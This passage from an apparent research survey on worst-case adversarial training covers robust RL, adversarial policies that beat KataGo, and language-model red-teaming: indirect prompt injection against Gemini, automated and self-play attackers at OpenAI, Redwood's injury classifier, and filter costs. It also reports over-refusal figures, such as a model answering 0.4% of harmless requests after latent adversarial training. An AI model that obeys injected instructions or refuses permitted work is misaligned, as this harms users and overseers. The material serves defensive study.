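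These results weaken earlier claims that policies can become robust without losing ordinary performance. Running ordinary episodes is enough to estimate ordinary return, but worst-case scores are much less reliable because they depend on the attackers tried so far, and a better attacker can lower them. A method may keep its ordinary return simply because it has gained less robustness than its developers think.

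Andam and colleagues did not test BARPO or either version of VALT. Those methods had small measured losses in ordinary performance on several robots, but how much robustness they gained in exchange remains uncertain. Claims that a method greatly reduces ordinary performance can also be misleading, as with pure maximin training, because a better training method may improve both ordinary performance and robustness.

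### Switching between policies

Liu and colleagues proposed keeping a fast policy for ordinary use and a cautious one for attacks, and shifting between them according to their returns. This might let a developer avoid the loss of performance when there is no attack.

On HalfCheetah, a BARPO policy trained with a weight of 0.1 on the robustness loss scored 5,133 without an attack and 749 under the strongest attack. With a weight of 0.3, it scored 4,837 and 3,181, and with a weight of 1, it scored 3,843 and 3,436. A system that held the policies trained with weights of 0.1 and 1, and had learned which to use, would score 5,133 when nobody attacked and 3,436 when someone always did, beating the 0.3 policy in both cases.

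A system that chooses between the policies by comparing returns does less well when attacks are occasional. Suppose an attack occurs in 10% of episodes and reduces each policy to its worst score. The fast policy then averages about 4,695 and the cautious one about 3,802. The system will choose the fast policy, even though its return falls to 749 in one episode out of ten. It would choose the cautious policy only if attacks occurred in about a third of episodes or more.

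This is the right choice for a robot whose worst failure is running slowly, but for a system that must never cause a disaster, it repeats the mistake of average-case training. Switching in time would require a warning before the harm, such as a sensor reading that contradicts the others. The developer also needs at least one policy that resists the attack, and the evaluation with 2,328 attackers shows that a developer can easily be wrong about whether a policy does.

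### Adversaries that beat KataGo

The robots in these experiments act directly from a policy network. Go programs such as KataGo are closer to the system that Christiano described, because they also use a value function and a tree search to choose a move. KataGo is open-source and was trained much like AlphaZero. The adversary can only play legal moves and can't falsify the board position that KataGo receives.

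Go should also be a favourable case for worst-case training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the game involves no fundamental trade-off between ordinary and robust performance, because a perfect player would be hard for everyone to beat, including an opponent who had studied its habits. Any loss of ordinary strength must therefore come from training.

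In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned a strategy called the cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring around a small group of its opponent's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, but it does not detect the danger in time.

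The adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one step of the tree search. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at about 64 visits. KataGo still lost 72% of the games with 10 million visits per move, so even a very strong search did not correct an error in what the networks had learned. Yet the adversary is a weak player that loses to human amateurs.

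### Training the weakness away

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding hand-written positions based on the attack to KataGo's training. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from these positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Wang and colleagues explain that this mild form of adversarial training was meant to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games.

It stopped the original adversary, but not new versions of it. The table gives the results of the strongest cyclic adversaries against successive programs.

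| Program under attack | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 visits |

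The rise from 47% to 75% shows that another year of this training failed to remove the weakness, though it doesn't prove that KataGo became easier to beat, because the adversaries differ. In February 2024 the developer added positions from two newly discovered attacks, but a third attack still beat the program in May.

One of those new attacks, which did not involve rings, led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit in a position where the rules then prevented it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 program at 512 visits, but did much worse against deeper search.

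KataGo kept improving in ordinary play throughout this period, which is mildly encouraging because the small share of adversarial games apparently did no great harm. But the program also received much ordinary training and a better network design, so its progress can't show whether it would have been even stronger without those games.

Tseng and colleagues measured the loss more directly. Starting from the undefended 2022 program, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the adversary. In the defensive part of each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They chose this share, which was far larger than the developer had used, knowing that ordinary strength might suffer.

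The hardened Go program was weaker than the original, even though it had received more training. When the two played each other with 4,096 visits each, the hardened program lost 66% of the games, a gap of about 115 points on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for such games. It is very probably still far better than any person, since both programs were searching much more deeply than superhuman play requires, but a developer competing with other Go programs would notice the difference.

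In return for this loss, the hardened program gained partial protection. The best adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 97% against the original program to 59% against the hardened one. Another adversary, which had no access to the versions of KataGo from the earlier rounds, won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Deeper search protected the hardened program against that adversary much better than it had protected the original program.

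### Why each repair covered so little

In each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat its current adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and it remained strong against those from earlier rounds. The next adversary then changed the size of the ring, its location or the stones inside it, and usually started winning again. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the network apparently learned a separate defence for each one.

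This could explain both the weak protection and the loss of ordinary strength. A network that learned the general rule of capturing the inner group before losing the ring could use it against every variation. A network that learns each variation separately has to spend training on many positions that almost never occur in ordinary games. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and the loss of strength may also depend on details such as the 18% share.

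Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo's vulnerability came from its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board and might therefore struggle with large rings of stones. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but a retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They also mention a hybrid of the two designs that beat a convolutional network of similar size in ordinary play and handled a set of cyclic positions better. The hybrid was still vulnerable. Changing the network's design may therefore improve both ordinary play and robustness, whereas extra training has improved one at the expense of the other.

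All these defences were designed to win games, but under Christiano's proposal a losing blunder would count as an honest mistake. The Go results therefore leave open whether training can remove a narrower class of forbidden acts. They are still discouraging, because people can tell a novice the right response in a sentence, and KataGo did not learn it reliably from many examples.

Defending against a fixed attack took little effort compared with finding it. For this reason, Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks, or using methods that train against a population of opponents. They also suggest updating the program while it is in use, so it can respond as an adversary learns. This is practical for a Go program because it loses only a few games to each new attack before it is repaired.

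## What worst-case training costs in computation, data and model size

The returns measured on robots and in Go show interference with average performance but don't measure overhead in computation, data and network size. Christiano's proposal needs both the interference and the overhead to be small, and a developer with a fixed budget can't fully separate them.

### Where the training time goes

Robust training adds work mainly by searching for a harmful observation at every update, calculating ranges for the network's outputs, or training a second agent as the adversary. Andam and colleagues timed their own versions of these methods on HalfCheetah, training each agent for 2 million steps. The table sets PPO's total training time to 1.

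| Method | Total time | Collecting experience | Updating networks | Range calculations (part of updating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.78 | – |
| Advis, similar batch size | 1.42 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.31 |
| SA-PPO | 1.86 | 0.32 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| RADIAL | 2.03 | 0.32 | 1.69 | 0.57 |
| WocaR | 2.11 | 0.32 | 1.78 | 0.01 |
| ATLA | 2.14 | 0.65 | 1.47 | – |
| PA-ATLA | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 | – |

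For SA-PPO and RADIAL, the range calculations account for more than half of the added time. WocaR uses a kind of range that takes less computation. Its added time comes mostly from other steps, probably its extra value network and the 50-step search for the lowest-valued action an adversary could cause.

ATLA's adversary collects as much experience as the agent does, so both columns roughly double. PA-ATLA takes as long as ATLA to update its networks, but longer to collect experience because it has to search for a suitable altered observation at every step.

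Small differences in the table mean little. SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR collect ordinary episodes the same way PPO does, but took about 50% longer to do so, which must be due to the implementation. The default version of Advis finished in 74% of PPO's time because it used larger batches, running five copies of the simulator at once while the other methods ran two. PPO would presumably also be faster with those settings.

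Li and colleagues report that BARPO takes about twice as long as PPO and needs no significant extra memory. Liang and colleagues trained three robust agents on Atari games for 6 million frames each on the same hardware. The Atari counterpart of SA-PPO took about 35 hours, RADIAL about 17 and WocaR about 18. They also found that WocaR needed half as many steps as RADIAL or ATLA on three of the four robots, so a method's total computation depends on how soon the developer can stop training as well as on the computation per step.

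How these ratios carry over to a larger system depends on how its training time is split between simulation and network updates. Suppose one method doubles the time spent updating the network, and another, which trains a second agent, doubles both update and simulation time. If simulation takes 90% of ordinary training time, the first method takes 1.1 times as long as ordinary training and the second takes twice as long. If simulation takes only 10%, the first takes 1.9 times as long and the second still takes twice as long, so avoiding a second agent saves little time.

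Range calculations multiply the computation needed to run the network by a constant factor, as Liang and colleagues point out, so the relative increase need not grow with the task. The computation needed for a learned adversary is less predictable. When the observations are images, the adversary's problem may be harder than the agent's. A complicated task may also require several adversaries, since a policy that learns to resist one can still fail against another. Nakanishi and colleagues describe a 2025 method that trains against a group of about ten.

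### Tuning and testing

A robust method adds at least one setting to tune, the weight on the worst case. Trying four weights, as Andam and colleagues did for SA-PPO, quadruples the number of training runs in a full search over settings.

Testing can take far more computation than training. Andam and colleagues evaluated six methods against 2,328 learned attackers each, which took about 8,292 CPU-hours per robot, or about 1,382 per method. Li and colleagues trained BARPO on HalfCheetah in about two hours on a 64-core processor, which is at most about 128 CPU-hours, less than a tenth as much. The 8,292 hours exclude the tests used to choose each method's settings.

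Testing can take less computation if the attackers' settings are sampled at random instead of trying every combination. In tests with 7 to 56 samples, the random search never found a stronger attack than the full search had, although it came closer as the number of samples grew.

A developer could train with little computation and skip most of this testing, but would then not know how robust the policy was. For Christiano's purposes, the overhead therefore includes thorough testing and any queries that verification needs.

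### How much more data robust learning needs

Theorists measure the data requirement by sample complexity, the number of samples needed to find a policy whose return is within some tolerance Δ of the best achievable. Most results assume a generative model, meaning a simulator that can start from any state, take any action and return a random next state. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, ordinary reinforcement learning needs about

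S·A / [(1 − γ)³Δ²]

samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Early results suggested that robust learning needed far more data than ordinary learning. When training must allow for a limited shift of probability between outcomes, Panaganti and Kalathil's method needs at most about S²·A / [(1 − γ)⁴Δ²] samples. For a task with 1,000 states and γ at 0.99, that is 100,000 times the figure for ordinary learning. They didn't know whether the problem required that many samples or their proof gave too loose a bound.

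The proof was too loose. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, show that this kind of robust learning never needs more samples than ordinary learning, again ignoring constants and logarithms, and often needs fewer. If nature can move a probability of up to σ after each action, the requirement is

S·A / [(1 − γ)²Δ²] × min{1/(1 − γ), 1/σ}

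With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and an uncertainty radius σ of 0.1, this sample requirement is a tenth of that for ordinary training. Shi and colleagues also prove that no method can succeed with substantially fewer samples.

A short calculation shows why robustness can make learning easier. Let R be the difference in worst-case value between the best state and the worst. One step's reward can add at most 1 to this difference. Nature can then move a probability of σ from the best next state to the worst, so at most a share 1 − σ of the difference carries over:

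R ≤ 1 + γ(1 − σ)R

With the same numbers, R is at most about 9.2, whereas ordinary values can differ by up to 100. Estimating values to within a fixed tolerance takes fewer samples when the values are closer together.

The result reverses when nature's power depends on how likely an event already is. This happens if the developer limits nature by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of altered to original probabilities. With a limit of 0.5, nature can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 5%, but can't introduce a disaster whose original probability is zero. The developer therefore has to find out whether the disaster is possible, which can take millions of samples.

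*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account of this case. One of its lower bounds multiplies the ordinary requirement by σ²(1 − γ)/p, where σ is now the limit on the divergence and p is the smallest non-zero transition probability. The table compares some cases with γ = 0.99.

| What limits nature | Size of the limit | Samples compared with ordinary learning |
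|---|---|---|
| Total probability moved | 0.1 | About a tenth |
| Chi-square divergence | 1 | About 100 times |
| KL divergence, rarest transition one in a million | 0.5 | At least about 2,500 times |
| KL divergence, rarest transition one in a million | Below one in a million | About the same |

Shi and colleagues also studied the chi-square divergence, which averages the squares of the relative changes in probability. It too gives nature more power over events that are already more likely.

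Once the KL limit reaches log(1/p), about 13.8 for a one-in-a-million transition, the worst case can make even the rarest outcome certain. The exact probabilities then no longer matter, so the developer only has to see every possible outcome at least once. Wang and colleagues show that this takes about S·A/p samples, however small the tolerance.

In these newer results, the number of states and actions affects ordinary and robust learning equally. A longer horizon or a rarer disaster can make robust learning need more data relative to ordinary learning, but a larger task doesn't by itself. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the chi-square penalty from about 100 times to about 1,000 times, but it also increases the reduction in the first row from 10 times to 100 times.

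The amount of data needed also depends on the structure of the uncertainty set. In *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2021) found that their data requirements were generally larger when the worst case is chosen separately for each state but not for each action. A developer who links the worst case across actions to avoid an overcautious policy may therefore need more data.

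A low data requirement also says nothing about interference, since the resulting policy may still do badly on ordinary inputs.

### States that training never reaches

Real agents usually learn by trial and error and can't choose which state to start from. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove that efficient robust learning is impossible in general under this restriction, even for some problems that are easy with a generative model, which can sample transitions from any state.

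Suppose a delivery robot trains in a simulator where it never slips, but in use it may slide into a ditch. Whether it gets out depends on what it does there, but it will never encounter a ditch in the simulator, no matter how long it trains. In the examples that Lu and colleagues construct, every learner faces at least one problem on which its average loss per episode stays above a fixed level, however many episodes it runs.

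Learning becomes efficient again if the worst state is assumed to have a value of zero whatever the agent does. For example, if falling into a ditch always ends a robot's delivery, the robot only has to learn to avoid the ditch. Under this assumption, a larger uncertainty set again reduces the amount of data needed. For episodes of 100 steps in which nature can shift a probability of 0.1 between next states after each action, robust learning needs about a tenth as many samples as ordinary learning.

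The assumption fits disasters from which no action could recover, but not Christiano's requirement that a policy behave acceptably in a strange situation. To meet that requirement, the developer has to build the situation into the simulator or, if that can't be done, as with the factors of RSA-2048, find a way to train on a description of it.

*Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) shows that when a policy is learned from previously collected data, robust learning can be at least as hard as ordinary learning for small KL limits. The paper's method doesn't need data on every action in every state.

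### Whether a robust network has to be larger

In the 2018 discussion of his research programme, Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered photograph correctly requires a larger network than classifying most of them correctly. He expected it to require more data too. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data.

Theory supports the first part of this guess. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a network with p parameters that fits n training examples, each described by d numbers. About n parameters can be enough to fit the examples. But the network's sensitivity, meaning how sharply its output can change with its input, must be at least roughly

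√(nd/p)

Keeping the model's sensitivity low takes about nd parameters, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of values in each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million.

The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the network fits the examples more closely than this noise should allow. It also assumes that the d numbers vary fairly freely. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the real requirement for images is probably much lower. If a similar law holds for policies, the extra size would grow with the amount of detail in each observation, so a robot with 348 sensor readings would need a far larger increase than one with ten.

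A larger network isn't always the best use of extra computation. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose robust CIFAR-10 classifier still fell short of ordinary accuracy, studied how robustness depends on model size, the amount of data and the quality of artificially generated training images. They found that earlier record-holders had balanced these badly. By balancing them better, they beat the previous record with 20% less computation in training and 70% less in use. But they also predict that robustness will level off at about 90%, so a larger network won't remove all the failures.

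Christiano's proposal may need a much smaller increase, because a policy that only has to avoid unacceptable acts does not have to be insensitive everywhere. If harmless inaction is always available, a fairly crude test for danger might be enough. It is unknown how much capacity such a test needs for a property like corrigibility.

Enlarging the network also adds more computation over time than extra training does, because the adversary runs only during training, while a larger network needs more computation every time the policy acts. Filters that check a language model's inputs and outputs similarly add computation each time the model is used.

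### How a fixed budget turns overhead into interference

If a developer can pay for the overhead on top of ordinary training, it need not reduce average performance. With a fixed budget, it usually does. Suppose the best possible return is 100, and ordinary training on the full budget reaches 90. Suppose also that the shortfall is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training steps. A method that takes k times as long per step can afford only 1/k as many steps, so its return is

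100 − 10√k

| Method | Time per step, relative to PPO | Return on the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 90 |
| Advis | 1.42 | 88.1 |
| RADIAL | 2.03 | 85.8 |
| PA-ATLA | 3.87 | 80.3 |

These losses would occur even if the worst-case objective did no harm. Andam and colleagues trained every agent for the same number of steps, so the agents' returns don't reflect these losses. In the time RADIAL took, PPO could have trained for about 4 million steps instead of 2 million.

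The loss depends on how much more ordinary training could still raise the score. If PPO had already reached 99 in this example, RADIAL would lose only about 0.4 points. Overhead therefore lowers scores least on tasks where more training no longer helps much, and most where other methods still improve quickly with more training.

A model can also be too small for worst-case training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks of several sizes to classify handwritten digits. After ordinary training, even the smallest classified unaltered digits well. When trained on digits altered by a strong adversary, the same small networks learned nothing useful and failed even on unaltered digits. Larger networks learned to classify both kinds. Testing only the small networks would have suggested that no network could do well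 on both.

Andam and colleagues used the same small network, with two layers of 64 neurons, for every method. Its limited capacity may have caused some of the loss in ordinary return that robust methods showed on these robots, and a larger network might recover it.

Christiano's standard is that alignment should take a shrinking share of resources as systems grow. A method that always doubles training time doesn't meet this standard, because half of that time goes to the worst case however large the system becomes. Applying the slower update to only 5% of training steps would reduce the overhead from 100% to 5%. But KataGo's developer used even less worst-case training than that, and new versions of the attack still beat the program.

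## Measured effects on language models

A language model is a policy that observes the text so far and chooses the next token (a word or part of a word). When the model works as an agent, some of what it writes has effects outside the conversation, for example by sending an email or running a program. An episode can be a single answer or a task with hundreds of steps.

Language models have no single measure of ordinary performance comparable to a robot's return, so researchers use several:

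- **Task scores** give the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Two common tests are GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME, an American mathematics competition.
- **Quality ratings** show how often people, or another model, prefer its answers to a rival's.
- **Needless refusals** are harmless requests that the model declines.

The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that make the model do something forbidden. This is an average over the attacks researchers tried, so the rate can be low even when one attack nearly always works.

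### Redwood's injury experiment

In 2022, the research organisation Redwood Research carried out the first direct test of Christiano's idea, in a project he had proposed. The task was to continue a fan-fiction story by one sentence without adding an injury. According to *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Redwood left the writing model unchanged and trained a smaller model as a classifier to estimate how likely each sentence was to add an injury. The program generated sentences until the classifier accepted one.

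Redwood set a very strict threshold, rejecting any sentence with an estimated chance of injury above about 0.2%. The classifier then rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, and 50–60% of all sentences the writing model proposed. This hardly affected quality, because the program could always draw another sentence. Raters preferred the filtered sentence in 49.4% of comparisons with an unfiltered one, where 50% would mean no difference. Filtering did make the program slower, since it needed two to two and a half draws for every sentence it kept.

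Of about 100,000 random examples, 2,447 contained injuries, and the final classifier missed two of these. An earlier version trained without adversarial examples also missed two. The strict threshold made the classifier reliable on ordinary inputs, and adversarial training did not measurably improve that reliability.

The adversarial training had three rounds. Contractors first wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier failed to detect, then a language model paraphrased their examples, and finally the contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After the three rounds, the average time contractors needed to fool the classifier had risen from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

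Training roughly doubled the attackers' work, with no measurable effect on average performance. Critics replied that the first doubling is probably the easiest, and that they had hoped for an improvement of several orders of magnitude. Ziegler, who led the project, told AXRP that the results were "a little bit disappointing" and that the classifier was probably still weak against other kinds of attack.

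Redwood's researchers later said their first announcement had been too positive. They suspected the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. One researcher needed only about 40 minutes to write an explicit description of an injury that the classifier rated as almost certainly harmless. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the attacks. With a threshold of 50% instead of 0.2%, it judged more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted examples harmless, although about two-thirds of them described injuries.

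The absence of interference is weak evidence for Christiano's condition, because a classifier that learned little from the attacks was unlikely to get worse at anything else. The failures were also benign in his sense, because the classifier let injuries through when it misinterpreted the sentence. Redwood's researchers concluded that a better test would forbid something that takes skill to do, so that a policy could comply simply by not doing it.

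### Malicious instructions in documents

Later experiments trained the policy itself, often in products that people use. An assistant that reads someone's email may come across a stranger's instruction to forward private information, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The assistant should ignore the instruction and finish its user's task.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist these attacks. The team wrote realistic conversations in which the model uses tools and handles private data, then ran automated attackers to find malicious text that worked. They produced a correct response to each attack and trained the model on the results, using supervised examples and reinforcement learning. To limit interference with the model's usual behavior, they kept the correct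 responses close to what it would normally write.

Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 in two scenarios with three automated attackers that could adapt to it. The average success rate fell from about 89% against Gemini 2.0 to 42% against Gemini 2.5, but the size of the drop varied widely. One attacker's success rate in a calendar scenario fell from 98.6% to zero, while another's fell only from 100% to 94.6%. When they replayed attacks written for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%, which would have made Gemini 2.5 look much safer than it was.

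Google DeepMind reports no noticeable loss of ability from adversarial training and says that the belief that it always makes models worse "does not hold in practice". As evidence, it cites Gemini 2.5 matching other leading models on a public ranking based on users' preferences. The ranking shows that the model was competitive, but not whether it would have been better without adversarial training.

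*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct comparison by OpenAI, which trained GPT-5-Mini to prioritize instructions from OpenAI, the application's developer, the user, and any documents or tools, in that order. Each training task has a simple rule, such as never revealing a certain number, and a short program that checks whether the model broke it. An attacking model tests messages on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, revises them, and submits the best one for training. The training also includes some ordinary tasks to preserve the model's abilities.

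| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks resisted, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Success rate of human attackers | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| GPQA | 83% | 83% |
| AIME 2024 | 93% | 94% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| Score for users' preferred style | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Harmless requests handled correctly, tasks like those in training | 79% | 100% |
| Harmless requests handled correctly, separate test | 91% | 90% |

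The exam scores did not fall, but people would probably rate the answers lower. A developer who tested only science and mathematics questions would have found no interference. The attacks themselves may not have caused the decline, because any further training on narrow tasks can change how a model writes.

Needless refusals depended heavily on one part of the training data. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as asking for a password that the instructions described as public, and counted a refusal as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the model resisted slightly more attacks, 95.7% instead of 94.1%, but its average score on the tests of needless refusal fell from 95% to 83%, and its helpfulness in sensitive conversations fell from 0.77 to 0.61. These were large losses for a 1.6-point gain in robustness, similar to the trade-off that the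 maximin objective produced in the simulated robots.

### Self-play between attacker and defender

In the OpenAI experiment, the attacker used feedback from the model but did not learn. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Self-RedTeam, that trains the attacker and the defender at the same time. One model plays both roles. As attacker, it rewrites a harmful request to look innocent or a harmless one to look dangerous, and as defender, it answers the rewritten request. A separate model judges who won, and the defender loses if it helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

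They prove that if a simpler version of this game reaches equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender's answer to every request is safe. The proof assumes that a refusal scores zero and an unsafe answer scores less. If some request led to an unsafe answer, the attacker would always send it, and the defender could do better by refusing everything, so the game would not be at equilibrium. Like Christiano's proposal, the argument depends on inaction being acceptable. "Safe" here means only that the judging model would approve.

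Real training doesn't reach that equilibrium. Each cell in the table gives results before and after training. The attacks and the disguised harmless requests come from the same collection. Chat quality is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4o's.

| Model | Attack success | Disguised harmless requests answered | Chat quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 74% / 37% | 99% / 97% | 36.9 / 38.1 |
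| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 68% / 21% | 98% / 94% | 24.7 / 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 with its safety training removed | 99% / 24% | 99% / 81% | 19.7 / 16.3 |

The Qwen model became safer with almost no loss of ordinary performance. The Llama models gained more robustness but lost more ordinary performance, especially the one that started with no safety training. None of the models became robust in absolute terms. An attacker that planned over several turns of conversation still succeeded against the trained Qwen model in 66% of cases, compared with 76% before training.

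The Qwen result also depended on mixing ordinary training with self-play. Self-play alone cut attack success to 27%, but chat quality fell from 36.9 to 21.0. Liu and colleagues then added 30,000 ordinary examples, with answers written by the original model. This raised chat quality to 38.1, but attack success also rose, to 37%. On simulated robots, adding the ordinary loss to worst-case training had a similar effect.

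Training against a learning attacker took 44–48% longer than training on a fixed set of attacks, because the model had to write new attacks as it went. Self-RedTeam uses reinforcement learning without a value function, so it tests only half of what Christiano wanted to train for the worst case.

OpenAI has used self-play on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that learned by trying to mislead a group of defending models. Earlier attempts with a single defender often produced an attacker that relied on one narrow kind of trick. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they could not succeed by refusing to do anything. OpenAI then used the attacker's messages to train GPT-5.6.

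In new attacks modelled on a public competition, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. On one difficult class of attack, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attempts and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The gains were smaller on kinds of attack and task that Wallace and colleagues kept out of training, where GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attempts. They don't compare GPT-5.6 with a version that lacked this training, so the amount of interference is unknown. Training the attacker took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, but OpenAI can use the same attacker on later models.

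### Training on altered activations

Latent adversarial training puts into practice Christiano's suggestion of letting the adversary change some of the policy's internal calculations. The adversary changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, instead of writing messages. According to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), such changes can uncover weaknesses without an example of an input that triggers them.

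*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a typical version of the objective:

minimise over θ: max over δ: L(harmless answer) − L(harmful answer), subject to ‖δ‖ < 6

Here θ is the model's weights, δ is the change to its activations, and L is a loss that is low when the model assigns an answer high probability. For each request, the adversary takes 16 small steps towards the δ that most favours the harmful answer over the harmless one. Training then adjusts the weights to make the harmless answer more likely than the harmful one despite that change.

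Liu and colleagues applied this method to two models and found that it almost eliminated harmful answers. But on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the share that the Llama model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%, and the Qwen model's share fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. After Self-RedTeam training, the Llama model answered 94.8% and the Qwen model 96.4%. A related method, circuit breakers, preserved the Qwen model's abilities but reduced attack success only from 30.3% to 29.7%.

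An overly broad pseudo-input could cause near-total refusal like this, because altered activations can put the network into a state that no real message would produce. However, the comparison comes from researchers with a competing method, and other settings might have produced better results.

Researchers have several ways to limit the drop in average performance. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies a variant of adversarial training that alters only the numbers representing the input text. The training also includes ordinary conversations and stops optimizing an objective once its loss is low enough. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) trains for just 20 steps with random changes to the activations, then blends the new weights with the original ones.

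### Whether safety training lowers reasoning scores

Some researchers argue that safety training, with or without an adversary, makes models worse at reasoning. The best-known evidence comes from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*. They further trained a 32-billion-parameter model, which had already learned to reason at length before answering, on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. The model refused after a short, fixed thought in one set of examples and after long reasoning in the other.

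| Stage | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After adding immediate refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After adding reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training the model to refuse immediately made it very safe but removed everything it had gained from learning to reason. Training it on reasoned refusals lowered its reasoning performance by only 7 points, but it still gave harmful answers almost a third of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

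Huang and colleagues' results for a second model suggest a different explanation. After training on reasoned refusals, the model's GPQA score fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Because the model became no safer, a gain in safety can't explain its loss of reasoning ability. The training examples must have caused the loss, perhaps because they differed too much from the model's usual way of reasoning. A third model lost only 1 point on GPQA, and Huang and colleagues suspect it lost so little because a closely related model had generated the examples. The third model also became only a little safer, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%.

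If this explanation is right, better examples should reduce the loss. An earlier study that used the same kind of reasoned refusals found improvements on some reasoning tests. After training that rewarded its own attempts and included ordinary tasks, GPT-5-Mini became harder to attack and kept its GPQA and AIME scores. The Gemini and Self-RedTeam training also used answers close to what the models would have written anyway. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two other remedies: using shorter reasoning in the safety examples and freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning.

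*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice of general performance and reports that existing remedies still left a slight loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) measures the tax as any fall in a model's reasoning score after safety training, so the tax can be zero. The second definition is more useful here because the dispute is over whether the loss is inevitable. The GPT-5-Mini result is evidence against an inevitable loss in exam scores, but not in the quality of ordinary conversation.

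### Moving the cost to a filter

A developer can leave the policy unchanged by adding a separately trained filter, as Redwood did. The model then keeps its full ability on every answer the filter lets through, but the filter causes needless refusals and adds running time. Rejecting a quarter of harmless sentences was acceptable for Redwood's filter because the program then generated a replacement, but a filter that ends a conversation has to be far more selective.

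Anthropic built filters to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both the added computation and the refusal rate. Their system first applies a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the model's activations. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced them. Only exchanges the probe flags as suspicious go on to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The system refused 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic.

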